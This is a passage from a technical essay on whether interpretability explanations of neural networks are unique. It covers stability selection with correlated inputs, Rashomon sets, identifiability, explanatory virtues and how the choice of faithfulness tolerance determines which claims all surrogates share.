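Faletto and Bien recover that "at least one" claim by grouping correlated variables into clusters and counting how often the procedure selects any member of each cluster. In their simple case, with a large enough sample, the cluster of $X_1$ and $X_2$ scores at least as high as $X_3$ on average. Shah and Samworth's bounds still hold when clusters replace variables. For prediction, Faletto and Bien replace each cluster with an average of its members, optionally weighted by how often the procedure selected each one.

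The analyst has to supply the clusters or estimate them from the data, and the bounds hold for any grouping, even a useless one. If all the inputs go into one cluster, the procedure will select it every time, and the analyst will learn only that the network uses at least one input. A cluster of postcode and surname could matter a great deal to a regulator, but adding income would make it much harder to act on.

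In *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025) score each input by how well the selected inputs can reproduce it, averaged over the subsamples, which avoids fixing the groups in advance. In one breast cancer data set, the genes H3F3A and EIF5B have a correlation of 0.974. Suppose the procedure selects one gene in half the subsamples and the other gene in the other half. Ordinary stability selection gives each a score of 0.5. Under the new measure, a gene scores 1 when it is selected and at least $0.974^2$, or about 0.95, when the other is selected, so its average is at least 0.97.

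The method returns several models, because a single model with every high-scoring input would include both copies. A pair of near-copies gets a low score as a set because the subsamples rarely capture the small difference between them. If IL1RN and IAPP, another pair of near-copies, are also stable, the method returns four models, each with one gene from each pair. In a simulation with a threshold of 0.8, ordinary stability selection kept no variables and had a test error of 17.38. The cluster version kept eight and had an error of 9.20, while a model from the new method kept twelve and had an error of 0.32.

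Zhang and colleagues connect this to the Rashomon effect, and a list of interchangeable models is closer to a Rashomon set than a single stable model is. But their similarity measure depends only on how the inputs relate to one another, so both H3F3A and EIF5B can score highly even if the network uses H3F3A and ignores EIF5B. These scores can support the claim that either gene can serve in a faithful surrogate, but they don't show which one the network uses.

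Others remove the correlation between variables before selecting any. Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2025), in *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation*, rank the variables by how well they predict the outcome, then replace each one with the part of it that the variables ranked above it can't reproduce. Among strongly correlated variables, the highest-ranked keeps the shared information and the others keep only small remainders, so the selections are no longer split among them. But the order then determines which one is selected. In their toy example, the outcome depended on $X_1$, and $X_2$ was equal to $0.8X_1$. When they swapped the two columns without ranking them, the lasso selected whichever came first. The full method relies on the ranking to put relevant variables ahead of irrelevant ones that are correlated with them. It computes that ranking only once, from all the data, so the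 resampling doesn't test whether the order would recur.

*A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) uses a ranking less strictly, to adjust the penalty on each variable. Any fixed preference among near-copies tends to make the selection more consistent, whichever copy the network uses. Consistency alone is therefore weak evidence that one of these methods has found the right input. For instance, *TangledFeatures* (2025) reports nearly identical selections across resamples on data where a rival method often kept different redundant inputs. This improves reproducibility but doesn't show whether the inputs it kept are the right ones.

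An irrelevant input can recur even without any such preference. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026), in *2D Stability Selection*, simulated five relevant variables that were uncorrelated with one another and ten irrelevant variables that were each correlated with the relevant ones. The lasso can select an irrelevant variable, however large the sample, if its correlations with the relevant ones add up to more than 1 after allowing for the direction of each effect. Such a variable can partly stand in for several relevant ones at once, which lowers the total penalty. In the simulation the sum was 1.153, and the lasso selected the irrelevant variables in 47% of half-samples on average, compared with 56% for the four weaker relevant ones. Resampling doesn't help because every half-sample contains the same correlations.

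Their remedy is to add random noise to the variables themselves and keep those that are still selected at many noise levels. At a moderate level, the lasso selected the irrelevant variables in only 9% of half-samples. In the simulations, a different penalty also excluded them without added noise, and in other cases noise can make the selection worse. With a network, the analyst can check more directly by holding every other input fixed, changing the suspect one and running the network again. If the output ever changes, the network uses that input, and if it never changes over many varied trials, the network probably ignores it.

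## The case for narrowing the set or accepting many explanations

Some researchers think agreement among faithful surrogates is the wrong goal. When two contradictory explanations of a network pass every test, some want stronger tests, better reasons for choosing between them, or a network that allows fewer explanations. Others accept several explanations, provided each is useful.

### Explanations as answers to queries

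*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out what it takes for a network to have only one explanation. (The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon.) It treats an explanation as a surrogate that has to answer queries about the network, and defines an interpretability task by three choices:

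- A distribution $\mu$ of queries. A query can ask what the network outputs on some input, or what it would output if someone forced an internal component to a given value.
- A class $G$ of admissible explanations, which is the surrogate family.
- An error measure $D$, which scores the difference between the surrogate's answer and the network's.

If $q(f)$ is the network's answer to a query and $g(q)$ is the surrogate's, the mismatch is the average error over queries:

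$$M_\mu(g) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(f),\, g(q))\big].$$

Familiar scores, such as TREPAN's fidelity, are special cases. For TREPAN, the queries are about which class the network assigns to an example, $G$ is the set of decision trees, and each disagreement counts as an error of 1.

The task is identifiable if exactly one surrogate in $G$ has the lowest mismatch, ignoring differences the analyst declared irrelevant beforehand. Identifiability depends on the network and all three choices, so one analyst can find a unique explanation where another finds dozens. The size of the lowest mismatch also matters, because a unique best explanation is of little use if it answers most queries badly.

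### Why adding queries can only remove exact fits

Suppose at least one surrogate answers every query correctly. The best surrogates are then the ones that make no errors, so a new query can eliminate some of them but can't bring back one that has already given a wrong answer. Asking fewer queries therefore can't make an explanation unique.

This argument requires that an exact fit exists. Suppose the network is $x_1 + x_2$ and the class contains only two surrogates, "$x_1$ alone" and "$x_2$ alone". If the queries vary $x_1$ and keep $x_2$ at zero, "$x_1$ alone" fits perfectly and is the unique best explanation. If the analyst then adds equally many queries that vary $x_2$ in the same way and keep $x_1$ at zero, each surrogate fails on half the queries and they tie.

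The argument also doesn't cover Rashomon sets with a tolerance above zero. In the running example of $x_1 + x_2$ with correlated inputs, the weights (1.3, 0.7) have a mismatch of 0.018, so a tolerance of 0.01 excludes them. Suppose the analyst adds the input (0, 0) and makes it half of all queries. Every weighted sum outputs 0 there, as does the network, so the average mismatch falls to 0.009 and the set now includes the surrogate it had excluded. Applying the tolerance to each kind of query separately would prevent this, because a low mismatch on easy queries could no longer offset a high mismatch on hard ones.

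Identifiability therefore doesn't remove the need for the consensus rule. The running example was identifiable, with (1, 1) as its only exact fit, but it still had two surrogates with an R² of 0.995 and opposite rankings. When an exact fit exists, the analyst can use it and ignore the others, but readable surrogates of real networks are seldom exact.

### A network with two sufficient pathways

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a very small network. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals $X$, and either component alone would be enough to produce it.

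The four candidate explanations are circuits that contain neither component, only A, only B, or both. To run a circuit, the analyst sets every component outside it to 0. On ordinary inputs, the A-only circuit, the B-only circuit, and the circuit with both all output $X$, matching the network perfectly.

An analyst can tell them apart by forcing a component to a value. If the analyst forces A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input. The B-only circuit has no working A, so it still outputs $X$ and is wrong whenever $X$ is 0. If the analyst forces A to 0, the network still gets $X$ through B, but the A-only circuit always outputs 0 and is wrong whenever $X$ is 1. The table gives the share of wrong answers if $X$ is 1 half the time. The last column mixes five kinds of query equally: ordinary runs, and runs with A or B forced to 0 or 1.

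| Circuit | Ordinary runs only | All five kinds of query |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A only | 0 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Only the circuit with both components remains faithful under the richer queries, so the task is now identifiable. A consensus advocate can accept this, because the extra queries provide new evidence about the network. Before them, the rule allowed no conclusion about whether the network uses A, but "the network uses A" is now an invariant.

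Finding the right queries in a large network is difficult because a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it. Covering many kinds of intervention also takes a lot of data. Even if one explanation scores highly on well-chosen interventions, an incompatible one may score just as highly.

### Underspecification and overdetermination

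*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why a task may not be identifiable. One is underspecification, which means that the observations are too weak to distinguish among the many models that could fit them. It mainly affects predictive methods, such as attributions, probes (small classifiers that predict some property from a network's internal activations) and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite those activations as sparse combinations of learned features. The paper proposes restricting the class of explanations, for example by penalising complexity.

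Overdetermination is a property of the network itself, which has several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. It mainly affects methods that intervene on components. Researchers who switch off an apparently important component sometimes find that the behaviour doesn't change, because another pathway takes over. Restricting the class of surrogate models doesn't help much, so the proposed remedy is a richer set of queries, usually with more targeted interventions.

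This pairing of problems and remedies is only a rule of thumb. Correlated data left the weights in the running example underspecified, yet a single query at (1, −1) ruled out both lopsided surrogates without restricting the class. Where both remedies are available, the consensus advocate should prefer the query. Restricting the class also removes surrogates, and so can create new invariants, but it teaches the analyst nothing about the network. The paper partly accepts this point, since it says that researchers who restrict the class should report the restriction as an assumption rather than a finding.

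### Choosing by simplicity and other virtues

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, want interpretability researchers to make such choices systematically. One of their motivating cases is a pair of published explanations of the same model that both looked valid and contradicted each other. They draw on the philosophy of science for a list of "explanatory virtues", meaning properties that reliably indicate truth, and mark three as the most important for deciding between explanations:

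- Simplicity.
- Fruitfulness, which is how probable the explanation makes data that nobody had when they devised it.
- Being hard to vary. An explanation $E$ is hard to vary if no small edit increases $\log P(x \mid E) - k(E)$, where $P(x \mid E)$ is the probability it gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity.

Requiring surrogates to be hard to vary could help the consensus rule with flexible model families, where a surrogate altered on a small patch of inputs can block almost any claim about one applicant. Undoing the alteration makes the surrogate simpler and more accurate, so it isn't hard to vary. An analyst could discard such surrogates first and then look for invariants among the rest. But a strict version of this test would also discard every surrogate that a small edit would improve even slightly, leaving only local best fits, some of which may be only trivially better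 than their neighbours.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of entities it posits, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently. For example, a sum of ten inputs that all have weight 1 has more entities than a sum of three inputs with weights to eight decimal places, but it may well take fewer bits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that for sparse autoencoders, replacing a count of active features with description length made the explanation unique. But they define description length relative to a background theory, so someone with a different background theory could find a different explanation shortest.

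#### Why symmetry defeats these preferences

In the two-pathway network, swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged but turns the A-only circuit into the B-only circuit. Any score that treats A and B alike, whether it measures simplicity, elegance or prior probability, must therefore give both circuits the same value. Only an arbitrary preference, such as favoring A because it comes first in the code, could break the tie, and that would not make the A-only circuit a better explanation.

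Requiring explanations to be hard to vary doesn't help choose between the circuits either if the data are ordinary runs. Deleting A from the A-only circuit ruins the fit, and adding B makes the circuit more complex without improving the fit, so the A-only circuit passes. By symmetry, so does the B-only circuit. Preferring small circuits makes things worse, because it rejects the circuit with both components, the only one that still fits under the richer queries.

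Trained networks are rarely this symmetric, so a virtue such as simplicity will often favor one explanation, but the difference may be a single connection. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one more node. In their experiments on very small networks, simplicity could not single out one explanation.

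Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value unification, which means explaining many behaviours with the same parts. This could provide real evidence for choosing between equally faithful explanations. If a second behaviour runs through A alone, explaining both behaviours takes fewer parts when A is used for the first one too. But leaving out B would still be wrong, because the network uses both for the first behaviour.

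They see more promise in compact proofs. Researchers turn an explanation into a program that proves a lower bound on the network's accuracy, and a better explanation should give a tighter bound or a shorter proof. This at least ties simplicity to something a computer can check. In 2025, nobody knew how to get informative bounds this way for much larger models. One explanation can also give a tighter bound while another gives a shorter proof.

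#### The belief that there is one true explanation

People may also look for a unique explanation because they think the network really has one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They argue that each network has a unique "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the internal structures it has learned. On their account, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, which is stricter than matching outputs. Part of their case is that networks predict new data so well that it would be a miracle if their representations corresponded to nothing real.

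Even if realists are right that there is one true explanation, someone still has to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that recovering the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out, which is what identifiability means. Without that evidence, the consensus rule still suits a realist well, because its conclusions are true as long as the true explanation is in the Rashomon set.

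### Training a network so that fewer decompositions fit

Developers can also try to settle the explanation before the network exists. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Before training it, the developers fixed a library of more than 33,000 human-readable concepts and labelled the training text with them. Just before the output, the model rewrites its internal state as a sum of concept vectors and a remainder. The score $\ell_y$ of each possible output token $y$ is then exactly

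$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept explains. How much a concept added to a token's score has one answer, and anyone with the model can calculate it without a surrogate. The developers argue that this constrains the Rashomon set during training, because every run has to use the same library and the same formula.

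They report that concepts accounted for 85% of the size of the output scores after the first stage of training and 89% after the last. A language model judge rated how well the tokens each concept promotes fit its label, and the average rating rose from 3.73 to 3.81 out of 5. The interpretability measures improved with scale in smaller models trained with a wide range of computing budgets.

The loss in ability seems moderate at first. The base model averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8. The gap was wider after the model was trained to follow instructions. It then scored 33.6 on a somewhat different set of benchmarks, while five such models averaged 45.4.

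This is good evidence that developers can build named concepts into a capable model, but weaker evidence that fewer explanations fit. The 89% includes "unknown" concepts, which the model learns during training and which have no label from the library. The developers' measure of overlap between known and unknown concepts also worsened during instruction training, from 1.55 to 2.86, where lower is better. Overlap brings back the problem with correlated inputs, because different training runs can divide the credit differently between two concepts that carry the same information.

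All these measures score one model at a time. To learn whether training had narrowed the set, researchers would have to train the model several times and compare the contributions for the same text. The consensus rule would then be useful, because claims about concepts that held in every run would not depend on chance differences between runs.

For a single finished model, the formula gives a definite explanation of only the last step of the computation. The concept module has about 4% of the parameters, and there can still be many competing explanations of why the rest of the network activated a concept. The developers say their guarantee covers specified questions, not the whole model. The approach also doesn't help an auditor whose bank already runs an ordinary network.

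### Accepting several useful explanations

Having many explanations may not be a problem. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view in which an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network does, helps people control it or supports their decisions. There is a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

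The comparison overstates how closely most surrogates agree. The two formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment, but rival explanations of a network usually agree only on the queries that somebody has tried. For example, the A-only and B-only circuits both predict ordinary runs perfectly. But suppose an engineer wants to stop the network from ever outputting 1. The A-only circuit implies that disabling A is enough, and the B-only circuit implies the same about B. Both are wrong, because the other pathway can still produce a 1.

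A pragmatist who requires explanations to guide intervention would test this advice and reject both circuits. In practice, the requirement works like adding queries. If two explanations agree about every intervention anyone might attempt, they share all their predictions, and the consensus advocate can assert those predictions too. The explanations then disagree only about the mechanism, which the pragmatist doesn't need to resolve and on which the consensus advocate abstains.

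*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) collects many explanations on purpose. One language model agent writes explanations in ordinary language, another makes predictions from them, and a third revises the instructions until the prediction error settles. The final explanation combines all those that are about equally faithful and equally useful for prediction. The method outperformed strong baselines at predicting customer churn, patient survival and clicks on a live-streaming platform. However, Li uses "faithfulness" to mean closeness to the real relationships in the data, so better predictions don't show how any particular network works.

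Li argues for keeping a set of explanations because every simplified explanation is wrong somewhere, and a change in the mix of inputs can expose the error. Suppose an explanation's average loss exceeds the true model's by at least $\delta$ within some region, while their overall losses differ by at most $\varepsilon_0$. If a share $\lambda$ of the inputs now comes from that region and the rest follow the old mix, the explanation's excess loss is at least $\lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.01$, a share of one tenth gives an excess loss of at least 0.04. A set of explanations protects against this only if its members are wrong in different regions.

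Li also simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula, trained several accurate models on them, and compared the average size of the Shapley values. Li uses the differences between models to argue that no single explanation is reliable.

| Input | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Multi-layer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
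| Credit history | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| Utilisation | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |

The table supports the consensus rule fairly well. All five models correctly rank inquiries first and credit history second. They disagree only about delinquencies and utilisation, whose true values are nearly equal. The rule would keep five of the six pairwise comparisons, all of them true, and draw no conclusion about the near-tie. Five models fitted to one simple formula can't establish much, but they do show that the rule can still yield conclusions when explanations vary.

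### Reporting every explanation that fits

When a task isn't identifiable, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well (the equivalence class) instead of picking one arbitrarily. With limited data, the analyst would report a confidence set of explanations. For the two-pathway network on ordinary runs, the equivalence class contains the A-only circuit, the B-only circuit and the circuit with both A and B.

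This advice is close to the consensus rule, since a reader can work out every invariant from the class, such as "the network uses A or B". It is better in that the reader can also see where the members disagree, which suggests what to test next. Here the obvious test is to force A to 1. But a class with thousands of circuits is no more readable than the network, so invariants are then a practical way to describe it.

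The paper also suggests a Bayesian version, in which the analyst gives each explanation a prior probability and updates it after each query to the network. This works well for explanations that predict different answers, but if two explanations predict the same answer to every query, the evidence can't change the ratio of their probabilities. If an analyst has seen only ordinary runs and concludes that the A-only circuit is twice as likely as the B-only circuit, that ratio must have come from the prior.

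## How the tolerance decides what counts as shared

Whether analysts list every faithful surrogate or assert only what the surrogates share, they first have to decide how faithful a surrogate must be. For the network $x_1 + x_2$ with correlated inputs, "$x_1$ pushes the output up" is true of every surrogate with an R² of at least 0.96, but not of every surrogate with an R² of at least 0.94. The network is the same in both cases, so a claim about what the surrogates share means little unless the tolerance is stated.

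### Why a looser tolerance can only remove claims

Suppose an analyst raises the tolerance from $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_2$. Every surrogate with a mismatch of at most $\varepsilon_1$ also has a mismatch of at most $\varepsilon_2$, so $R(\varepsilon_1)$ lies inside $R(\varepsilon_2)$. Anything true of every surrogate in the larger set is also true of every surrogate in the smaller one. Raising the tolerance may therefore remove invariants, but it can't create any.

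This holds only if the surrogate family, the faithfulness measure and the inputs stay the same. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, smaller sets of networks often disagreed more than larger ones, but this isn't a counterexample because the larger sets didn't necessarily contain the smaller ones.

The argument also covers only statements that hold for every model in the set. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) measure how easily someone could pick a good model for its explanation. They find the input that the largest share of good models rank among their few most important, and subtract that share from one. This score can fall as the tolerance rises. Suppose five of ten models rank income first, and a looser tolerance admits ten more that all do the same. The share ranking income first rises from 50% to 75%, so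 the score falls from 0.5 to 0.25. "Income ranks first" is still not an invariant, because the five models that rank another input first remain in the set.

### The two-input example at every tolerance

The output of $x_1 + x_2$ has a variance of 3.8 when the correlation is 0.9, so requiring an R² of at least $1 - s$ allows a mismatch of up to $3.8s$. Putting this into the ellipsoid formula gives

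$$w_1 = 1 \pm \sqrt{20s}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 2 \pm \sqrt{4s}.$$

| Lowest R² allowed | Range of $w_1$ | Range of $w_1 + w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.86 to 1.14 | 1.94 to 2.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 to 1.45 | 1.80 to 2.20 |
| 0.95 | 0 to 2 | 1.55 to 2.45 |
| 0.80 | −1 to 3 | 1.11 to 2.89 |
| 0 | −3.47 to 5.47 | 0 to 4 |

When R² must be at least 0.99, $w_1$ lies within 1 ± 0.447 and the sum of the weights within 2 ± 0.2. If the minimum R² is lowered to 0.95, the set includes the surrogate $1.9x_2$, in which $w_1$ is 0, so the sign of $w_1$ is no longer shared. The sign of the sum is shared at any minimum above 0. At 0, the set includes a surrogate that outputs zero for every input.

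Claims about the inputs together can therefore still hold at a tolerance too loose to support claims about each one. An analyst who accepts an R² of 0.8 can conclude that at least one of the weights is positive, but not which one, and that raising both inputs by the same amount raises the output. If the inputs were income and savings, a bank could tell an applicant that raising both by the same amount would help, without knowing how much each contributes.

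Some joint claims are less durable. "Both weights are positive" fails at an R² of 0.95, as soon as either of its two parts fails.

### Round percentages and the elbow rule

Researchers often set the tolerance at a round percentage. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a set of all models whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best, a level chosen as a "stabilized midpoint" of the values tried. On California house prices, 16 models qualified, all boosted ensembles. Woźnica and colleagues instead repeated their analysis at seven levels, from 1% to 25% of the best score.

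A percentage of the best error is a poor tolerance for surrogates because it is most lenient when the family fits worst. If the family contains the network, the best error is zero, so a 15% tolerance admits only exact copies. If the best surrogate has an R² of only 0.5, the same tolerance admits surrogates with an R² as low as 0.425.

Laberge and colleagues allowed their kernel models of COMPAS scores a penalised loss up to 2% above the minimum. They wanted to prove that good models disagreed about race, and a strict tolerance makes such a proof more convincing. But they also reported that every model agreed on the importance of age, and a strict tolerance makes agreement easier to get. They acknowledged that age might play a negligible role in models that performed worse.

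Laberge and colleagues used a utility curve to choose the tolerance for house prices. For each case, a single model with $d$ inputs yields $d$ statements about the signs of attributions and $d(d-1)/2$ comparisons, for a total of $d(d+1)/2$ statements. With 15 features, there are 120 statements per house. Utility is the share of these statements, over all cases, that the analyst can still assert at a given tolerance. They plotted utility against tolerance and looked for an "elbow", a bend after which the curve falls more slowly, because they wanted statements that would still hold if the tolerance were slightly higher. The elbow they picked allowed an extra error of 200 dollars on houses worth 50,000 to 500,000 dollars.

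It is reasonable to want claims that don't depend on the exact tolerance, but the utility curve reflects only the number of claims, not whether they are true or how faithful the surrogates are. An analyst who follows it will favour settings that yield many claims. Laberge and colleagues chose their surrogate family partly this way: among three kinds of additive model whose test errors did not differ significantly, they took the one whose utility fell most gradually as the tolerance increased.

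An elbow in the total is also weak evidence about any one statement, because the curve can be nearly flat while the statement an applicant cares about is close to failing. In the two-input example at the input (1, 1), two of the three possible statements hold at every R² above 0.95, and none hold below it, so stability gives no reason to prefer 0.999 to 0.97. Laberge and colleagues concede that it isn't clear what a good tolerance is, and say that most studies of Rashomon sets share this problem.

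### A margin for limited data

They saw more promise in a result by Fisher and colleagues that links the tolerance to sample size. An analyst usually estimates each model's loss from $n$ cases, so a model that belongs in the set can look slightly too poor to enter it. Fisher and colleagues correct for this by raising the tolerance to

$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon + 2B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

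where $B$ is the most that a model's loss on one case can differ from the reference model's. The range of any fixed property, such as a weight, over the enlarged sample set then contains its value for every model truly within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

If the loss is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, then $B = 1$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the extra tolerance is 8.6 percentage points for a thousand cases and 0.86 for a hundred thousand. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) has a related margin that grows with the logarithm of the number of models in the set. Fisher and colleagues admit that their similar bounds for reliance are too wide to be practical.

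Refuting a claim requires the opposite correction. A surrogate that contradicts the claim may be in the set only because of a lucky sample, so the analyst should apply a stricter tolerance to it or test it on many fresh inputs.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, based the tolerance entirely on sampling error. They trained 1,000 networks to read medical images, calculated a 95% confidence interval for each error rate, and counted two networks as equally good if their intervals overlapped. With 78 breast ultrasounds for validation, a network with a 5.1% error rate counted as equal to networks with error rates up to 21.8%, whereas with 10,832 retinal scans, a network with a 2.0% error rate counted as equal only to those with error rates up to 2.6%.

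Even this approach requires choosing a test. For one architecture on abdominal scans, the intervals excluded only 2 of 50 networks. McNemar's test, which compares two models on the cases where they differ, is more sensitive. On the validation images, it left only 8 of the other 49 networks indistinguishable from the best one.

When the analyst can query a network freely, the tolerance for its surrogates can't come from sampling error alone. Sampling error shrinks towards zero as queries accumulate, so eventually only the best surrogate would fall within the tolerance, even if it fit the network badly. Fisher and colleagues' formula avoids this problem by adding a margin for sampling error to an $\varepsilon$ that the analyst has chosen on other grounds.

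### What an error costs in use

Those other grounds could be the harm that errors would do. Burger (2026) argues in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* that no universal threshold exists, because acceptable error depends on the application and its consequences. Suppose a lender accepts a typical error of 0.2 in a surrogate of $x_1 + x_2$. Squaring this gives a tolerance of 0.04, or an R² of about 0.989, and both weights are positive in every faithful surrogate. A lender who accepts an error of 0.5 gets a tolerance of 0.25, or an R² of about 0.93, and can't assert the sign of either weight.

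Researchers already choose tolerances by performance on a task. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) tests a procedure that uses a set of models to decide which data to label next, and reports that average accuracy rose until the tolerance reached 0.016 and then declined. In *Horizon-Constrained Rashomon Sets for Chaotic Forecasting* (2026), the usefulness of the selected forecasts stayed within 5% of its peak for tolerances from 0.02 to 0.15. In both cases, performance suffered when the set was so small that it left out useful models or so large that it included bad ones.

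The consensus rule has no such peak, because it neither selects a model nor combines several. Including poor surrogates can only reduce the conclusions it supports. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) recommends that companies looking for a less discriminatory model allow the highest error they can accept. That is good advice when the search needs only one suitable model, but it minimises what can be concluded when every model must agree.

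A wrong prediction and a wrong explanation can also do very different amounts of harm. The surrogate with weights (1.3, 0.7) has a typical error of 0.13 on ordinary inputs. But if an applicant asks what raising $x_1$ alone by one unit would do, the surrogate predicts a gain of 1.3 when the network gives 1, an error of 0.3. An analyst who wants to give advice should base the tolerance on errors on questions like this.

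People may also disagree about the tolerance because they want different conclusions. A bank that wants to avoid the conclusion "the network uses postcode" has a reason to argue for a loose tolerance, since a single surrogate without postcode defeats the claim. Its critics have a reason to want a strict one. An honest estimate of the harms narrows this dispute, but the bank and its applicants seldom face the same harms.

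### Reporting where each claim breaks

For each claim, analysts could report the tolerance at which the surrogate models no longer all support it. In econometrics, Masten and Poirier (2017) do something similar with assumptions in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*. They start with a conclusion, such as "at least half of people benefit from a treatment", and calculate the weakest assumptions that still support it.

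"Inference on Breakdown Frontiers" relaxes two assumptions at once: that chance decided who received the treatment, and that people would keep the same rank in the outcome with or without it. The combinations of relaxations at which a conclusion stops following form a curve called the breakdown frontier. In data on child soldiers in Uganda and their later wages, sufficiently weak conclusions held even when both assumptions failed to some degree, while some stronger ones were more sensitive to the assumption about chance.

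When only one assumption is relaxed, the curve reduces to a point. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (2020) defines the breakdown point for the conclusion that the average effect is not negative as the largest relaxation at which every possible value of that effect is at least zero.

None of these works applies the method to surrogates of a network, so the following adaptation is only a suggestion. Define the breaking tolerance of a claim as the lowest mismatch of any surrogate that contradicts it:

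$$\varepsilon_{\text{break}} = \inf\{\, M(g) : g \in G,\ \text{the claim is false of } g \,\}.$$

At any tolerance below this, the claim is an invariant, provided at least one surrogate is faithful enough to be in the set. For the two-input network the breaking tolerances are:

| Claim | Most faithful surrogate that contradicts it | Breaking tolerance | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1 > 0.5$ | (0.5, 1.45) | 0.0475 | 0.9875 |
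| $w_1 > 0$ | (0, 1.9) | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| $w_1 + w_2 > 1$ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| $w_1 + w_2 > 0$ | (0, 0) | 3.8 | 0 |
| $w_1 > 0$ or $w_2 > 0$ | (0, 0) | 3.8 | 0 |

Readers can apply their own tolerance instead of the analyst's. A reader who thinks 0.98 is good enough can accept every claim except the first, and one who insists on 0.99 can accept them all. The table also lists the best counterexample to each claim, so a critic can examine it and perhaps test it against the network.

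As the tolerance grows, a stronger claim never stays shared after a weaker claim that it implies has failed, as Masten and Poirier found for assumptions. Any surrogate that contradicts "$w_1$ is above 0" also contradicts "$w_1$ is above 0.5", so the second claim fails no later than the first.

Finding the breaking tolerance is often no harder than checking a claim at one tolerance. For additive models, Laberge and colleagues' formula gives the range at every tolerance, so the analyst only has to find where the range reaches the threshold. Fisher and colleagues' method likewise bounds a model's reliance on an input at every level of loss. In families without such formulas, a search can find a surrogate that contradicts the claim, but a more faithful surrogate that also contradicts it may exist, so the analyst should report the result as an upper limit on the breaking tolerance.

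Some claims hold at every tolerance. In *Breakdown Analysis for Instrumental Variables with Binary Outcomes* (2025), the breakdown point is at its maximum of 1 if the conclusion holds even under the worst-case bounds. This is desirable there because the conclusion does not depend on the relaxed assumption. But a claim about surrogates that holds at every tolerance is true of every member of the family, however unfaithful, so we learn nothing about the network from it.

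### The same tolerance on different inputs

A breaking tolerance still depends on the inputs. If the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $\rho$, requiring an R² of at least $1-s$ gives

$$w_1 = 1 \pm \sqrt{\frac{2s}{1-\rho}}, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 2 \pm \sqrt{4s}.$$

The correlation between the inputs affects the range of $w_1$ but not the range of the sum of the weights. The claim "$x_1$ pushes the output up" stops holding for all the surrogates when the required R² falls to 0.5 with uncorrelated inputs, 0.95 with a correlation of 0.9, and 0.995 with a correlation of 0.99. At a required R² of 0.99, reducing the correlation from 0.9 to zero narrows the range of $w_1$ from ±0.447 to ±0.141. An analyst who kept the correlation at 0.9 would have to require an R² of 0.999 to get the same narrower range.

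What the surrogates share also depends on how faithfulness is measured. Suppose the analyst limits the largest error instead of the average, over all inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1. The largest error of a weighted sum is then $|w_1 - 1| + |w_2 - 1|$. If it may not exceed 0.2, $w_1$ lies within 1 ± 0.2 and $w_1 + w_2$ within 2 ± 0.2, so the total is no longer more tightly constrained than $w_1$. The surrogate (1.3, 0.7) has an R² of 0.995 but fails this test because its error at (1, −1) is 0.6.

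An analyst can require faithfulness under two measures at once. Woźnica and colleagues do this for models of data by keeping only those near the best on both. Which measure comes first can make a real difference. They compared two automated model-building programs, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 data sets. AutoGluon's best model had higher accuracy on 24, while H2O's had higher recall (the share of positive cases it found) on 25. For surrogates, a second requirement, like a tighter tolerance, can add invariants but not remove them.

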